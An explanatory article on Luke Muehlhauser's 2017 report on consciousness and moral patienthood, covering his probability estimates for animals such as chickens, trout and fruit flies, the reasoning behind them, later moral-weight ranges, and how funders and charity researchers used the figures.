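# Luke Muehlhauser's probability estimates of consciousness in animals

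## What are the estimates, and what does each number measure?

Luke Muehlhauser's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* gives two probability estimates about consciousness for each of six animals: chimpanzees, cows, chickens, rainbow trout, common fruit flies and Gazami crabs (an edible crab of East Asian waters). The two estimates measure different things. In 2017 Muehlhauser was a research analyst at the Open Philanthropy Project, a philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. The report is about 140,000 words long, including notes and appendices.

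The funder wanted such a report because it ranks causes partly by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, which requires deciding which beings to count. In Muehlhauser's example, the same sum could greatly improve the lives of 10,000 rainbow trout, 1,000 pigs or 100 adult humans. To compare these options, a funder needs to know whether trout matter at all and, if they do, how much. In the announcement of 6 June 2017, *New Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, he noted that experts, government agencies and advocacy groups agree that some animals deserve moral concern but show little agreement on which.

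Muehlhauser called the report "unusually personal", said that it did not necessarily reflect the funder's judgment, and offered it as one input among many. He was not a specialist on consciousness or moral status, and he warned readers not to take the report's length as a sign that he was. When he wrote an earlier report on insomnia treatments, he knew to read the randomized trials and could ignore most other studies. Experts on animal consciousness disagree even about what counts as evidence, so for this report he read widely but shallowly across fields in which he had no training. He wanted to find out whether he could persuade himself, and did not expect to persuade career researchers of anything surprising.

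### Conscious experience, moral patients and moral weight

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Presumably a healthy adult human is one and a rock is not. Lobsters, bees and human fetuses are harder cases. Philosophers have proposed many criteria, including the capacity for pleasure and pain, self-awareness, rational agency and membership of a species. Muehlhauser examined only phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. He thought it was perhaps the most widely endorsed criterion, and it was the one he felt surest of in his own values, though he doubted it was the only thing most people care about.

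Muehlhauser's estimates concern phenomenal consciousness. A creature is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. "Conscious" can also mean awake, able to sense and respond to one's surroundings, or aware of oneself as being aware, but those senses are not the ones used here. Because researchers agree on so little beyond this, Muehlhauser gave examples instead of a strict definition, a method he took from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Sights and sounds, vivid emotions and dreams are positive examples, and the release of growth hormone is a negative one. Consciousness is then the most obvious thing that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack.

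Muehlhauser added an example from his teens, when he would sometimes twist an ankle while chasing a basketball and notice nothing until the play ended, perhaps five seconds later. Then the pain flooded in. The pain was conscious, but as far as he knew, his nervous system's earlier response to the injury was not, even though he suspected a video would have shown him already favoring the ankle. He allowed that he could be wrong, since some process in his brain might have had an experience during those seconds that "he" could not access. But the example illustrates how an animal could react to injury without feeling anything. If a fish's response to damage is always like his own before he felt the pain, he was not sure he would care about it.

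The estimates don't measure moral weight, which is how much one being's welfare counts relative to another's if both are moral patients. Muehlhauser left it outside the report's scope, except for a short appendix on factors that might affect it, such as the intensity and duration of pleasure and pain.

### Four starting assumptions

He also brought to the question four views about what consciousness is, which he stated without trying to defend them in any detail.

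The first is physicalism, the view that physical processes will turn out to explain consciousness completely. Biologists set a precedent when they explained growth, metabolism and reproduction without the vital force that many people once thought living things must contain.

His second assumption is functionalism, the view that a system is conscious because of the kind of information processing it carries out, whatever it is made of. Memory and learning work like this, since both brains and some computer programs have them. On this view, an animal with a nervous system quite unlike a human brain could still be conscious, provided its nervous system carried out the right kind of processing.

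The third is illusionism, the view that some apparently central features of experience are illusions. For example, people have the impression that experience has an inner quality that no account of mechanisms could ever capture. Muehlhauser thought that people really do have this impression but that it is mistaken, so the task is to explain why they have it. The blind spot in each human eye, where the optic nerve leaves it, calls for the same kind of explanation. The visual field seems to have no gap there, and a scientist who knows about the blind spot tries to explain why vision seems continuous when it is not. Muehlhauser did not think that pain is unreal. As he used the word, consciousness exists but differs from what introspection suggests.

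The last assumption is that consciousness has a fuzzy boundary. Muehlhauser expected consciousness to be more like life than like water. Once chemists found that water is H2O, it was fairly clear what was water and what was not. Biologists found that life is a bundle of processes that come in many combinations, with viruses and bacterial spores somewhere at the edge. He found it hard to believe that a single mutation once separated parents with no experience from offspring with some.

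Muehlhauser was quite confident of physicalism, functionalism and (for humans at least) illusionism, and moderately confident of fuzziness. Other people are less sure. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that he cited, 56.5% accepted or leaned toward physicalism about the mind and 27.1% toward non-physicalism. Illusionism seems to be a minority position. He thought that physicalism and functionalism probably made little difference to his conclusions about animals, apart from ruling out some routes to panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a fundamental feature of all reality. He was unsure whether illusionism implied much either. Fuzziness is a bigger problem because it makes the question "is this animal conscious?" difficult to formulate, and some critics hold that it means there is no fact for the probabilities to be about.

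### The table

The figures apply to normally functioning adults. Muehlhauser picked the rainbow trout and the common fruit fly as well-studied representatives of fishes and insects. He also included one computer program, the version of AlphaGo that played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

| | Probability of consciousness | Probability of morally relevant consciousness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | >99% | >99% | under 1 point |
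| Chimpanzees | 85% | 90% | 5 points |
| Cows | 75% | 80% | 5 points |
| Chickens | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Rainbow trout | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Common fruit flies | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| Gazami crabs | 7% | 20% | 13 points |
| AlphaGo (2016) | <5% | <5% | under 5 points |

The first column gives Muehlhauser's credence that the animal is conscious in the sense fixed by the human examples. The second gives his credence that it has consciousness "of a sort I intuitively morally care about". The last column is the difference between the two. On both measures, he rates the mammals, the bird and the fish as more likely than not, and the two arthropods (the group that contains insects and crabs) as unlikely. His estimate for AlphaGo rests on largely separate reasoning. He could trace much of what the program did and saw nothing in it that looked like consciousness, but he kept his estimate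 above zero because some scholars hold theories that seem to imply it is conscious.

The second column combines Muehlhauser's guess about animals with a guess about what he would value if he knew more and had thought for longer. He treats moral judgments as forecasts of this kind, not as reports of objective moral facts. A reader could therefore accept every figure in the first column and reasonably give different figures in the second.

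### Why the second figure is never lower

Muehlhauser expected the morally relevant kind of consciousness to be a slightly broader category than the kind he had defined by example, "but perhaps not hugely" broader. His examples all come from humans, so they may include features that are peculiar to humans and morally unimportant. If illusionism is right, for example, a future theory might show that human experience depends partly on certain illusions, such as the impression that one's feelings can't be described. An animal without those illusions might not be conscious in the human sense but still have something going on inside it that Muehlhauser would want to protect.

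Muehlhauser suspected, though he called it just a hunch, that the processes behind the central illusions would prove important to what he cares about. He thought a person without them might feel pain only in the way he "felt" his ankle during the first five seconds. But he also raised the possibility that a mind with fewer illusions and better access to its own workings might have experiences of especially high moral weight.

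By these definitions, the second figure could also be lower than the first. Muehlhauser also doubted that he would care about a being that was conscious but found nothing pleasant or unpleasant, like the patients with pain asymbolia who notice painful stimuli but say they are not bothered. Such a being would count toward the first column but perhaps not the second. The gap between the two figures is therefore the probability that an animal has only the morally relevant kind of consciousness, minus the probability that it has only the kind defined by human examples.

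The gap for chimpanzees is 5 points, from 85% to 90%, which would hardly change anyone's decision. The gap for fruit flies is 15 points, from 10% to 25%, and the crab estimate nearly triples. At least 15 of the fruit fly's 25 points must come from cases in which the fly is not conscious in the sense of the human examples but has something that Muehlhauser would care about anyway. That is three fifths of the total, compared with about one eighteenth for the chimpanzee. The figures are rough, but the contrast would remain even if they were off by a good deal. Whether insects look like a marginal concern or a one-in-four chance of a serious one depends mostly on how far the morally relevant kind of consciousness extends beyond the human kind, and Muehlhauser had little more than intuition to judge that by.

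So anyone who quotes Muehlhauser's "number for insects" should say which one. In a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, he gave 10% for fruit flies and said explicitly that he was using the definition by example. He said that before the investigation he would probably have put it very low, perhaps under 5%.

### What the figures do not mean

Muehlhauser's 70% probability that chickens are conscious expresses how strongly he believed that a normal adult chicken has experiences at all. It does not mean that a chicken is 70% as conscious as a human, or that seven chickens in ten are conscious. He also thought that consciousness shades off gradually, but a person can be unsure whether something falls under a vague word. When asked about this on the forum, he replied that he could happily discuss how likely it was that a given city had a mountain in it, even though he regards "mountain"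 as an interpretation that people impose on the world. To make his credences more concrete, he wrote in the report that if someone offered him 100-to-1 odds that no fishes are conscious, to be settled by a poll of leading scientists forty years later, he would take the other side.

Muehlhauser's 70% for chickens is his probability that they are conscious, not an estimate of how much their welfare counts relative to a human's. The table doesn't cover that second quantity, called moral weight. If chickens are conscious, their suffering might matter about as much as human suffering or a thousandth as much, and the 70% would be the same either way. Muehlhauser found it very hard to justify a probability much below 1% or much above 99% for the animals that most interested the funder, but he thought moral weights could plausibly differ by factors of a thousand or more. He suspected that flies and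 crabs, if conscious, might have that much less moral weight than most mammals, though he had hardly thought about the question yet. A difference that large would far outweigh the difference in probability between fruit flies (25%) and humans (nearly 100%), which is only a factor of about four.

Muehlhauser set aside every criterion for moral patienthood except consciousness, so his figures don't include the chance that an animal is a moral patient on other grounds. The probability that an animal feels pain could be somewhat lower than his figure for consciousness, because pain must also be unpleasant. For fishes, he guessed that the difference was small, because if they are conscious at all, they probably find some injuries unpleasant.

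Muehlhauser did not think he had argued for his probabilities in the report. He surveyed kinds of evidence, gave his impressions of them, and then recorded the numbers his intuition produced. He called those numbers "made-up" in both the report and the announcement. He published them anyway because he thought a stated figure is easier for others to dispute than a vague opinion, and that anyone who treats fishes differently from rocks is already acting on something like a probability. He had trained himself to give well-calibrated answers to trivia questions, so that the things he called 70% likely turned out true about 70% of the time. He had no such evidence for his judgments about consciousness, and as far as he knew, neither did anyone else.

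## How did Muehlhauser arrive at the numbers?

Muehlhauser based his estimates on intuition, informed by several kinds of evidence that he considered very weak. He had hoped for a firmer basis, but he found no convincing theory of consciousness, which would have let him check which animals met its conditions. He also found no trait that consciousness requires, or that guarantees it, which would have let him rule whole groups of animals in or out.

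### Theories and lists of features

One example he used was the philosopher Michael Tye's theory that, roughly, a mental state is conscious if it represents things in finer detail than the creature has concepts for and is poised to affect its beliefs and desires. Tye applies this to blindsight, in which people with brain damage say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can guess correctly whether an X or an O is there. Because they don't believe their own guesses, Tye concludes that the information doesn't affect their beliefs and so isn't conscious. Muehlhauser wanted to know what "belief" means here, if it excludes these guesses but includes other weakly held impressions.

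He had a similar complaint about global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized systems at once. He couldn't see why sharing information this way should produce an experience, or make people insist that they have one. He thought several of these theories probably contained something true but explained too little and were too imprecise. He also noticed that theories of consciousness kept multiplying. He would have expected the field to discard some of them over the previous couple of decades if most researchers had found any of the others promising.

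Many writers on animal consciousness argue by analogy, listing features that seem to go with consciousness in humans and checking which animals have them. But they need some way to tell which similarities matter. Muehlhauser borrowed an example from the philosopher Gary Varner. Turkeys and cattle are both warm-blooded animals that people eat, but nobody infers that cattle hatch from eggs as turkeys do. People reject that inference because they understand reproduction, and nobody understands consciousness nearly as well. Muehlhauser drew up a table of about forty features, from brain mass to grief, and left most of its cells blank for lack of time.

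Many of the features usually taken as signs of consciousness also appear where consciousness seems to be absent. A slime mold, which has no neurons, can solve mazes and store memories. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient who stopped in mid-sentence during an epileptic seizure, drank from a coffee cup, touched a vase and walked to the door without responding to anyone. If a person can do that without awareness, similar behavior in a fish is not very strong evidence that the fish is aware.

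### Does consciousness require a cortex?

The most promising dividing line was the cortex, the outer layer of the brain's hemispheres, particularly the neocortex, which mammals have and fish lack. Researchers debate whether birds have a counterpart. If consciousness requires a neocortex, the line falls between cows and chickens, and the figures for chickens and trout should be close to zero.

Defenders of this view, such as the neuroscientist James Rose, cite several lines of evidence. People seem to be aware of activity in certain cortical regions but not elsewhere in the brain. Consciousness seems to disappear when injury disrupts those regions and to return when they recover. Muehlhauser had time to examine only the evidence from vision. The neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and David Milner think that one stream of visual processing identifies objects and produces conscious sight, while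 another guides movement without awareness. Their patient Dee Fletcher couldn't indicate a block's width with her finger and thumb, but when she reached for the block she opened her hand to the right width. Patients with optic ataxia, by contrast, can judge an object's size but can't fit their grip to it.

Muehlhauser thought this theory had a good chance of being right and a good chance of being quite mistaken. It would support the cortex view only if pain, emotion and memory followed the same pattern, and he did not check whether they do. Even then, it would support the view only for particular regions of the cortex, since the stream that guides movement without awareness also runs through the cortex.

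On the other side, the neuroscientist Björn Merker pointed to children with hydranencephaly, whose cerebral hemispheres are almost entirely missing. They smile, laugh, cry and prefer familiar people and toys. In a survey of 108 of their main caregivers, 94% thought the child could feel pain. Muehlhauser found this suggestive but not decisive, because the children can't describe any experiences, most have some remnants of cortex, and a brain that develops without a normal cortex may shift the cortex's functions to other regions. He also described Mike, a Colorado chicken that lived for 18 months after a farmer cut off most of its head in 1945, leaving most of the brain stem. Mike tried to preen and crow. This could mean that a brain stem is enough for consciousness or, if consciousness requires a cortex, that an animal can do a lot without being conscious.

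Even proof that humans need a cortex to be conscious would not show that other animals do. The researchers Jon Mallatt and Todd Feinberg have proposed that consciousness moved to the cortex from the tectum, a part of the midbrain, when mammals evolved from reptile-like ancestors. A fish might still rely on the tectum. To rule that out, researchers would need a general theory of how consciousness works, which they lack. Muehlhauser concluded that there wasn't even a "moderately strong" case for the cortex as a requirement. He had not refuted the view, but he no longer saw grounds for drawing a line between conscious and unconscious animals there, or anywhere else among animals with nervous systems.

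During the first few months, Muehlhauser's probabilities went up for a very wide range of animals, mainly because he had not found the reasons he had hoped for to exclude some of them.

### The 5% and 95% limits

Without a dividing line, Muehlhauser's views depended heavily on broader considerations, some of which favored animal consciousness and some of which counted against it. Programmers can almost always get the same behavior from many different programs, and he suspected that different processes in brains can also produce the same behavior. In principle, a gigantic table that listed a response to every possible input could behave exactly like a person, and he did not think it would be conscious. So an animal might do something clever without the kind of processing that makes humans conscious. He also thought that people attribute human-like minds to animals far too readily. He cited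 the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of rabbits that learned to fear something while wearing a patch over one eye, but showed no fear when experimenters moved the patch to the other eye. Muehlhauser doubted that a rabbit's experience, if it has any, is just a human's without the sophisticated reasoning.

On the other hand, researchers keep finding sophisticated behavior in more species. Muehlhauser distrusted many individual studies but expected the trend to survive even if, say, 60% of the findings that skeptics accept failed to replicate.

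All this left him unwilling to assign extreme probabilities. He found it hard to imagine how the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* could support consciousness. But he found it hard to justify a probability under 5% for any animal with at least a couple of orders of magnitude more neurons (roughly 30,000). Fruit flies (about 120,000) and Gazami crabs (perhaps 100,000) both have more than that. He also found it hard to justify a probability over 95% for any non-human species. He chose these limits by judgment and did not calculate them.

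In his question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Muehlhauser sketched how he might argue for a roughly 10% chance that Gazami crabs are conscious. Fairly simple processing might be enough for consciousness. Even if consciousness requires something more elaborate, such as a model of oneself, 100,000 neurons might be enough to run it. He also might be confused about something basic, so he should give some weight to the views of the many scholars who share his physicalism and functionalism and find it quite plausible that arthropods are conscious.

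He thought he could also argue for a roughly 10% chance that chimpanzees are *not* conscious. Simple learning processes, shaped by rewards, punishments and inherited biases, might produce nearly all animal behavior, even behavior that looks sophisticated. As support, he pointed to how much relatively simple artificial neural networks can learn. Consciousness might also depend on abilities to reason and to model oneself that humans have and chimpanzees lack, which could explain why chimpanzees don't seem able to learn language with human-like grammar. He was fairly confident that this combination of claims was false. He said he had lacked time to write out in full his best case that chimpanzees are not conscious, or his best case that insects are.

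### Four factors

When Muehlhauser asked himself what was driving his guesses between those limits, he identified four factors.

| | Last common ancestor with humans (million years ago) | Similarity to human brain anatomy | Sophistication of behavior | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 6.7 | High | High | about 28 billion (estimate) |
| Cows | 96.5 | Moderate/high | Low | about 10 billion (estimate) |
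| Chickens | 311.9 | Low/moderate | Low | about 221 million |
| Rainbow trout | 453.3 | Low | Low | about 12 million (guess) |
| Common fruit flies | 796.6 | Very low | Very low | 120,000 |
| Gazami crabs | 796.6 | Very low | Very low | about 100,000 (guess) |

He used evolutionary distance and brain anatomy for the same reason. Humans were the one species he knew to be conscious, and their brains produce their consciousness, so he considered animals more likely to be conscious if they resembled humans, especially in their brains. He based the anatomy ratings on features such as a midbrain, a neocortex and a prefrontal region found in primates, and he expected specialists to dispute the ratings.

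Muehlhauser counted sophisticated behavior as evidence of consciousness for two reasons. First, consciousness in humans seems especially tied to demanding tasks. People often react to injury without awareness, but he knew of no case of unconscious long-term logical planning. Second, theories of consciousness differ in how much they require. Some require only simple processing and a basic sense of the body, while others add long-term memory or control over attention, so an animal with sophisticated abilities meets the conditions of more theories.

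A brain with more neurons probably carries out a greater variety of computations, some of which might be conscious. It is also more likely to pass the threshold for consciousness, if there is one. The four factors overlap a good deal, since animals distantly related to humans tend to have brains less like ours. When all four support the same conclusion about an animal, they are therefore weaker evidence than four independent factors would be.

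Muehlhauser's probability of consciousness is 70% for chickens and 60% for trout. The trout's last common ancestor with humans lived about 141 million years before the chicken's, and chickens have roughly 18 times as many neurons. He guessed the trout's neuron count by comparing brain weights (3.5 grams for the chicken and 0.2 grams for the trout) and assuming that neuron numbers rise with brain size in the same way in both animals, though he called this assumption unrealistic. He rated the chicken's anatomy slightly closer to the human kind and rated both animals' behavior as low. He found no dividing line between birds and fishes, so he saw little justification for a large gap between their probabilities.

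Cows and chickens differ more than chickens and trout do on the same three factors. Their ancestry differs by about 215 million years, and a cow has perhaps 45 times as many neurons as a chicken. But the probability falls by only 5 points, from 75% for cows to 70% for chickens. No weighted sum of the four factors would give a smaller drop between cows and chickens than between chickens and trout. The figures are too round for 5 points to mean much, but the pattern fits Muehlhauser's statement that he had no formula.

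Muehlhauser wrote that his probabilities fall gradually as the factors weaken, with no particularly sharp drops among animals with nervous systems. Still, his estimates for trout and fruit flies differ by 50 percentage points, and he gave no estimates in between.

### Intuition first, factors afterwards

Muehlhauser produced the probabilities by intuition rather than calculating them from each animal's scores on the four factors. He then looked for what seemed to be influencing them, and only after that filled in the table. Afterward he kept thinking about how much such weak evidence should count, and the probabilities "shifted around a bit." The table therefore partly explains the probabilities after the fact and partly influenced the final figures. He acknowledged that he had limited insight into why his brain produced these numbers, so the causes may include things he never listed.

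Muehlhauser started recording his probabilities a few months into the investigation, in an online form that he filled in six times. The form began with two exercises meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. He wanted to see how his opinions were changing. He also thought that several guesses from one person might average out some errors, as guesses from a crowd can, though he didn't think this worked very well.

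Muehlhauser's answers changed very little between July and October 2016, which shows that he was not picking numbers at random. This is only weak evidence that the numbers were accurate, because he had the same assumptions and had read much the same material each time he filled in the form, and no exercise could make him completely forget his earlier answers.

### Hidden qualia

Muehlhauser changed his estimates again in January 2017, when he studied the possibility of hidden qualia. These are conscious experiences in the brain that introspection and verbal report can't reach. They could undermine an argument that consciousness is complex and therefore rare.

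That argument starts from unconscious processing in humans. In blindsight, and in the visual stream that guides movement, the brain processes detailed information and uses it to control behavior. Some simple theories, called first-order theories, imply that processing much like this should be conscious, but people report no experience of it. Consciousness must therefore require something more. According to higher-order theories, the brain must also represent its own states in some way. Fewer animals are likely to be conscious if consciousness has more requirements. Muehlhauser generally found this argument more persuasive than the simpler theories.

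The weak point is the step from "people report no experience" to "there is no experience." The stream that guides movement might have experiences of its own, cut off from the parts of the brain that introspect and speak. In that case, its processing is no evidence that consciousness needs anything more, and the simpler theories, which imply that many more animals are conscious, remain possible. By definition, nobody can find these hidden qualia by introspection, and without a good theory nobody can detect them from outside either, so the evidence has to be indirect.

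Muehlhauser gave "at least some weight" to the philosopher Ned Block's argument that people experience more than they can report. Block discussed G.K., a patient with a brain injury who could identify a single object on either side but, when shown objects on both sides, said he did not see the one on the left. When the object on the left was a face, a brain area that responds to faces became almost as active as when he reported seeing one. G.K. might have experienced the face without knowing it, or the activity might not have been enough for an experience. Block also drew on experiments in which people said they had seen how all eight rectangles in a display were oriented but could identify the orientation of only four. His critics offered other explanations of the same data, and Muehlhauser had not studied the experiments in detail.

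Split-brain patients, whose two hemispheres no longer communicate normally after surgery, may have two separate streams of consciousness. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga first thought they did, later suggested that only the left hemisphere produced consciousness, and by 2016 again saw "ample evidence" for two streams. Muehlhauser found the evidence unclear. He also noted that two streams would support simple theories less than Block's argument would, because a single human hemisphere is still enormously complex, so its being conscious would not show that simple processing can be.

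The philosopher Derek Shiller has added two more general arguments for hidden qualia. The first is that human senses evolved to pick up only some of the available information, and introspection is probably limited in the same way. The second is that there are five possible kinds of hidden qualia, and if each has a reasonable chance of existing, at least one probably does. For example, if each had an independent 20% chance, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. But the chances may not be independent, because none of the five kinds can exist if experience always requires access to introspection. Muehlhauser thought the argument from the limits of introspection was stronger.

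These arguments raised his probabilities "a bit," especially those for consciousness of a sort he would morally care about. One of his forum answers helps explain why those rose more. He did not think he would care about hidden processes that fell outside his definition of consciousness by example, and he would have bet against changing his mind. But he thought it at least weakly plausible that he would come to care about some of them after much longer reflection. That possibility raises only his probabilities for consciousness he would morally care about.

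### What changed for fruit flies

Muehlhauser's probability that fruit flies are conscious was 10% by the end of his investigation. He later recalled that it had been perhaps under 5% at the start. At first he couldn't see how a fruit fly could be conscious, and nearly all of his probability came from deferring to thoughtful people who had studied the question and found it plausible. By the end he had specific, though unlikely, ideas about how it might be true. He still reserved some probability for the possibility that his ideas about consciousness were wrong and that flies are conscious through some mechanism he did not find plausible.

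When Muehlhauser updated the report in January 2018, the fruit fly figure was still 10%. After the first version, he corrected his figure for the number of neurons in a chimpanzee brain from 6 billion to about 28 billion. Because he set his probabilities by intuition rather than with a formula, this large correction was something for him to weigh and did not automatically change the chimpanzee's probability.

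## How were the numbers used in deciding which animals to help?

Open Philanthropy was "on the fence" about funding work on fish welfare until Muehlhauser's early findings helped persuade it to start, long before he published his report. By 28 June 2017, when Muehlhauser took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, his colleague Lewis Bollard, who worked on farm animal welfare, had recommended more than $1 million in fish welfare grants.

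### The fish decision

The decision to help fish did not depend on the exact probabilities. Muehlhauser had found no good place to draw a line between chickens and fish, so he saw little justification for claiming a "knowably large difference" between their chances of being conscious. Humans also harm and kill far more fish than chickens, and some ways of helping fish seemed fairly cheap. This argument would still have worked if he had put chickens at 50% and trout at 40%, but it would have been much weaker if he had found a convincing reason to put trout at 1% and leave chickens at 70%.

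When Open Philanthropy recommended a further grant, to the Humane Slaughter Association, it listed three fish grants from the previous year, to Eurogroup for Animals, Dyrevernalliansen and the Albert Schweitzer Foundation. The new grant was for welfare research on farmed fish, but it could also cover crabs, lobsters, octopuses and squid. Muehlhauser had given Gazami crabs only a 7% or 20% probability of being conscious, depending on the definition, so a low estimate evidently did not rule an animal out.

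Muehlhauser listed the probabilities as the first output of his investigation, but he doubted that they were worth much for decisions yet and was "genuinely unsure" whether anyone should act on probabilities so poorly justified. He also warned that the fish grants could prove unwise even if none of the probabilities changed. Fish might turn out to have too little moral weight to justify helping them, while helping chickens would still be justified.

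The funder went ahead anyway, in line with two of its general policies. "Hits-based giving" means accepting that many grants will achieve little in the hope that a few achieve a great deal. "Worldview diversification" means dividing money among several plausible sets of values and assumptions.

One forum user asked why the funder's recommendations should rest on Muehlhauser's personal preferences. Muehlhauser replied that the people who made the farm animal grants had "substantial disagreements" with his moral intuitions and did not base their decisions on those intuitions alone.

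### From a probability to a comparison

A funder that does want to use the numbers needs three other quantities. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

**expected benefit = animals affected × probability of morally relevant consciousness × moral weight × welfare gain per animal**

Suppose the same sum could help either 10,000 trout or 1,000 chickens, and each animal would benefit equally by the standards of its own species. Muehlhauser's second column lists 70% for trout and 80% for chickens. Helping the trout then scores 10,000 × 0.7 = 7,000 times a trout's moral weight, and helping the chickens scores 1,000 × 0.8 = 800 times a chicken's. Helping the trout is better unless a trout's moral weight is less than about 11% (800/7,000) of a chicken's.

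Changing the probabilities makes little difference. With the figures from his first column (60% and 70%), the threshold rises only from 0.11 to 0.12. If the two animals had equal moral weight, the trout's probability would have to fall below 8% before the chickens became the better choice. But a trout could easily have a twentieth of a chicken's moral weight, and that alone would reverse the result.

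Moral weight can matter far more than probability, because probabilities between 1% and 99% differ by a factor of 99 at most, while Muehlhauser thought moral weights might differ by several orders of magnitude.

The calculation can also give absurd results when the number of possible beings is enormous. A forum user asked whether Muehlhauser assigned zero probability to electrons being conscious. There are so many electrons that even a minute probability of consciousness might make them outweigh every animal on Earth. He replied that this raised the problem of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of a vast benefit dominates a decision, and that he had no solution to it. In the meantime, the possibility of conscious electrons did not affect what he did.

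### Muehlhauser's guesses about moral weight

In *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight* (August 2018), Muehlhauser adapted some internal notes that he described as "brainstorming" and not as views he endorsed. He assumed, for simplicity, that only the moment-by-moment character of conscious experience matters morally. On that assumption, the question is how much ten seconds of a typical trout's experience of an injury matters compared with ten seconds of a typical human's experience of the same injury.

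He considered three features that might affect the answer. The first was the "clock speed" of consciousness. A hummingbird reacts to some things much faster than a person does. If its experience also runs three times as fast, a minute of its pleasure might contain three times as many moments and count three times as much.

The second was unity, or how much a creature's experiences belong together in one mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that animal experience is much less unified than human experience, so he gives most animals little moral weight. But less unity could raise an animal's moral weight. Someone who thinks that a split-brain patient has two streams of consciousness might give that patient about twice the moral weight of a person with one.

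The third was intensity. Muehlhauser guessed that he would endure about ten seconds of the worst pain he had ever felt to avoid about two months of the mildest discomfort. Two months is roughly five million seconds, so if he was close to indifferent between the two, the worst pain was about 500,000 times as bad per second as the mildest discomfort. He doubted that his worst pain was close to the worst possible.

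He then listed ranges that someone might reach if they cared most about clock speed and intensity and gave little extra value to abilities such as reflecting on one's life as a whole. Each range is meant to have an 80% chance of containing the right answer, assuming the animal is a moral patient.

| | Probability of morally relevant consciousness (2017) | Moral weight, with a human as 1 (2018) | Top of range divided by bottom |
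|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 90% | 0.001 to 2 | 2,000 |
| Pigs | not estimated | 0.0005 to 3.5 | 7,000 |
| Cows | 80% | 0.0001 to 5 | 50,000 |
| Chickens | 80% | 0.00005 to 10 | 200,000 |
| Rainbow trout | 70% | 0.00001 to 13 | 1.3 million |
| Fruit flies | 25% | 0.000001 to 20 | 20 million |

The low end of each range allows for the possibility that simpler brains produce far less intense experience. The high end allows for faster clock speeds, less unity and perhaps greater intensity, since an animal has no verbal thoughts to distract it from pain. Smaller animals therefore have both the lowest minimum and the highest maximum. Muehlhauser wrote that he would not be surprised to learn that his considered values gave pigs more weight than humans, or one ten-thousandth as much.

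These ranges don't settle the choice between helping 10,000 trout and 1,000 chickens. Helping the trout is better if both animals are at the bottom of their ranges, where a trout has a fifth of a chicken's weight, or if both are at the top, where a trout has slightly more weight than a chicken. But if the trout is at the bottom and the chicken at the top, a trout has a millionth of a chicken's weight, and helping the chickens is better. That combination seems unlikely, because the same considerations raise or lower both weights. The comparison between trout and chickens may therefore be more reliable than the comparison of either with humans.

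### Why averaging the weights is risky

Muehlhauser warned readers twice not to simply multiply these numbers, because of the two-envelope problem, in which the average of an uncertain ratio depends on which side of the ratio one holds fixed.

Suppose someone thinks a chicken's welfare is equally likely to matter as much as a human's or a hundredth as much. If the human's weight is fixed at 1, the chicken's average weight is (1 + 0.01)/2, or about 0.5. If the chicken's weight is fixed at 1, the human's average weight is (1 + 100)/2, or 50.5, which makes a chicken worth about 0.02 of a human. The person's beliefs are the same in both cases, but the answers differ by a factor of about 25.

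The researcher Carl Shulman gave a more extreme example in a 2023 forum discussion with Emily Oehlsen, who led the funder's global health and wellbeing grantmaking. In his example, moral weight might depend on how much of a brain's processing responds to rewards and punishments, and an elephant has millions of times as much of this processing as a fruit fly. If the fly's value is fixed, even a 1% chance that this is right makes the elephant immensely important on average. If the elephant's value is fixed instead, the same chance hardly matters, because it only lowers the fly's value from small to nearly zero. Muehlhauser's ranges all fix the human's value at 1, so simple averages of them favor small animals.

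### Other people's uses of the figures

Charity Entrepreneurship, an organization that researches and helps found new charities, used the 2017 probabilities directly. *Is it better to be a wild rat* (2018) describes its welfare score, which runs from −100 to +100 and combines eight criteria, including disease, hunger and the way the animal dies. Eight raters then scored 15 kinds of life for *From humans in Canada to battery caged chickens in the United States*. Charity Entrepreneurship took its "odds of feeling pain" from Muehlhauser's report and kept them separate from the welfare score. To estimate the value of an intervention, it multiplied the welfare points gained by those odds and by the number of animals affected.

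The label was slightly wrong. The 70% for chickens and 75% for cows come from Muehlhauser's first column, which gives the probability of consciousness, not specifically of pain.

The probabilities made little difference to the results. For example, a reader compared preventing the lives of 10 broiler chickens (raised for meat), each scoring −56, with preventing the lives of 20 beef cows, each scoring −20. Multiplied by the probabilities, 70% for chickens and 75% for cows, the totals were 392 and 300. The two probabilities were so similar that they barely affected the comparison. The team replied that the scores were annual and needed adjusting for length of life, since a broiler spends 42 days on the farm and a beef cow 402. That correction reverses the ranking, with totals of about 47 for the chickens and 330 for the cows.

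In December 2018 the same organization published *Which animals need the most help from the animal advocacy movement?* (Savoie, Sarek and Moss), an overall ranking of animals. The probability of sentience was one of five factors in the ranking. The others were the number of animals, how much each one suffered, how neglected they were, and whether a few specific causes accounted for most of their suffering. Wild and farmed fish were among the top priorities, along with turkeys, broiler chickens, wild rats and wild bugs.

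A reader asked whether animals with larger brains might feel more pain. The team linked to Muehlhauser's post on moral weight but said the arguments had not convinced it to include such a factor. It acknowledged that including one would change the ranking "quite a bit", especially for insects. The ranking used his probabilities but not his moral weights, and leaving out the weights has much the same effect as treating all sentient animals as equal. This probably helps explain how bugs reached the top group even though Muehlhauser gave fruit flies only a 10% chance of consciousness.

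In *Corporate campaigns for chicken welfare are 10,000 times as effective* (2022), Vasco Grilo used both sets of numbers to compare campaigns that press companies to treat chickens better with a fund run by GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly work on global health. To get a moral weight for chickens, he fitted a curve to the range of 0.00005 to 10, treating every order of magnitude as equally likely, and multiplied its average of about 3 by the 80% probability. This gave a chicken about 2.4 times the moral weight of a human.

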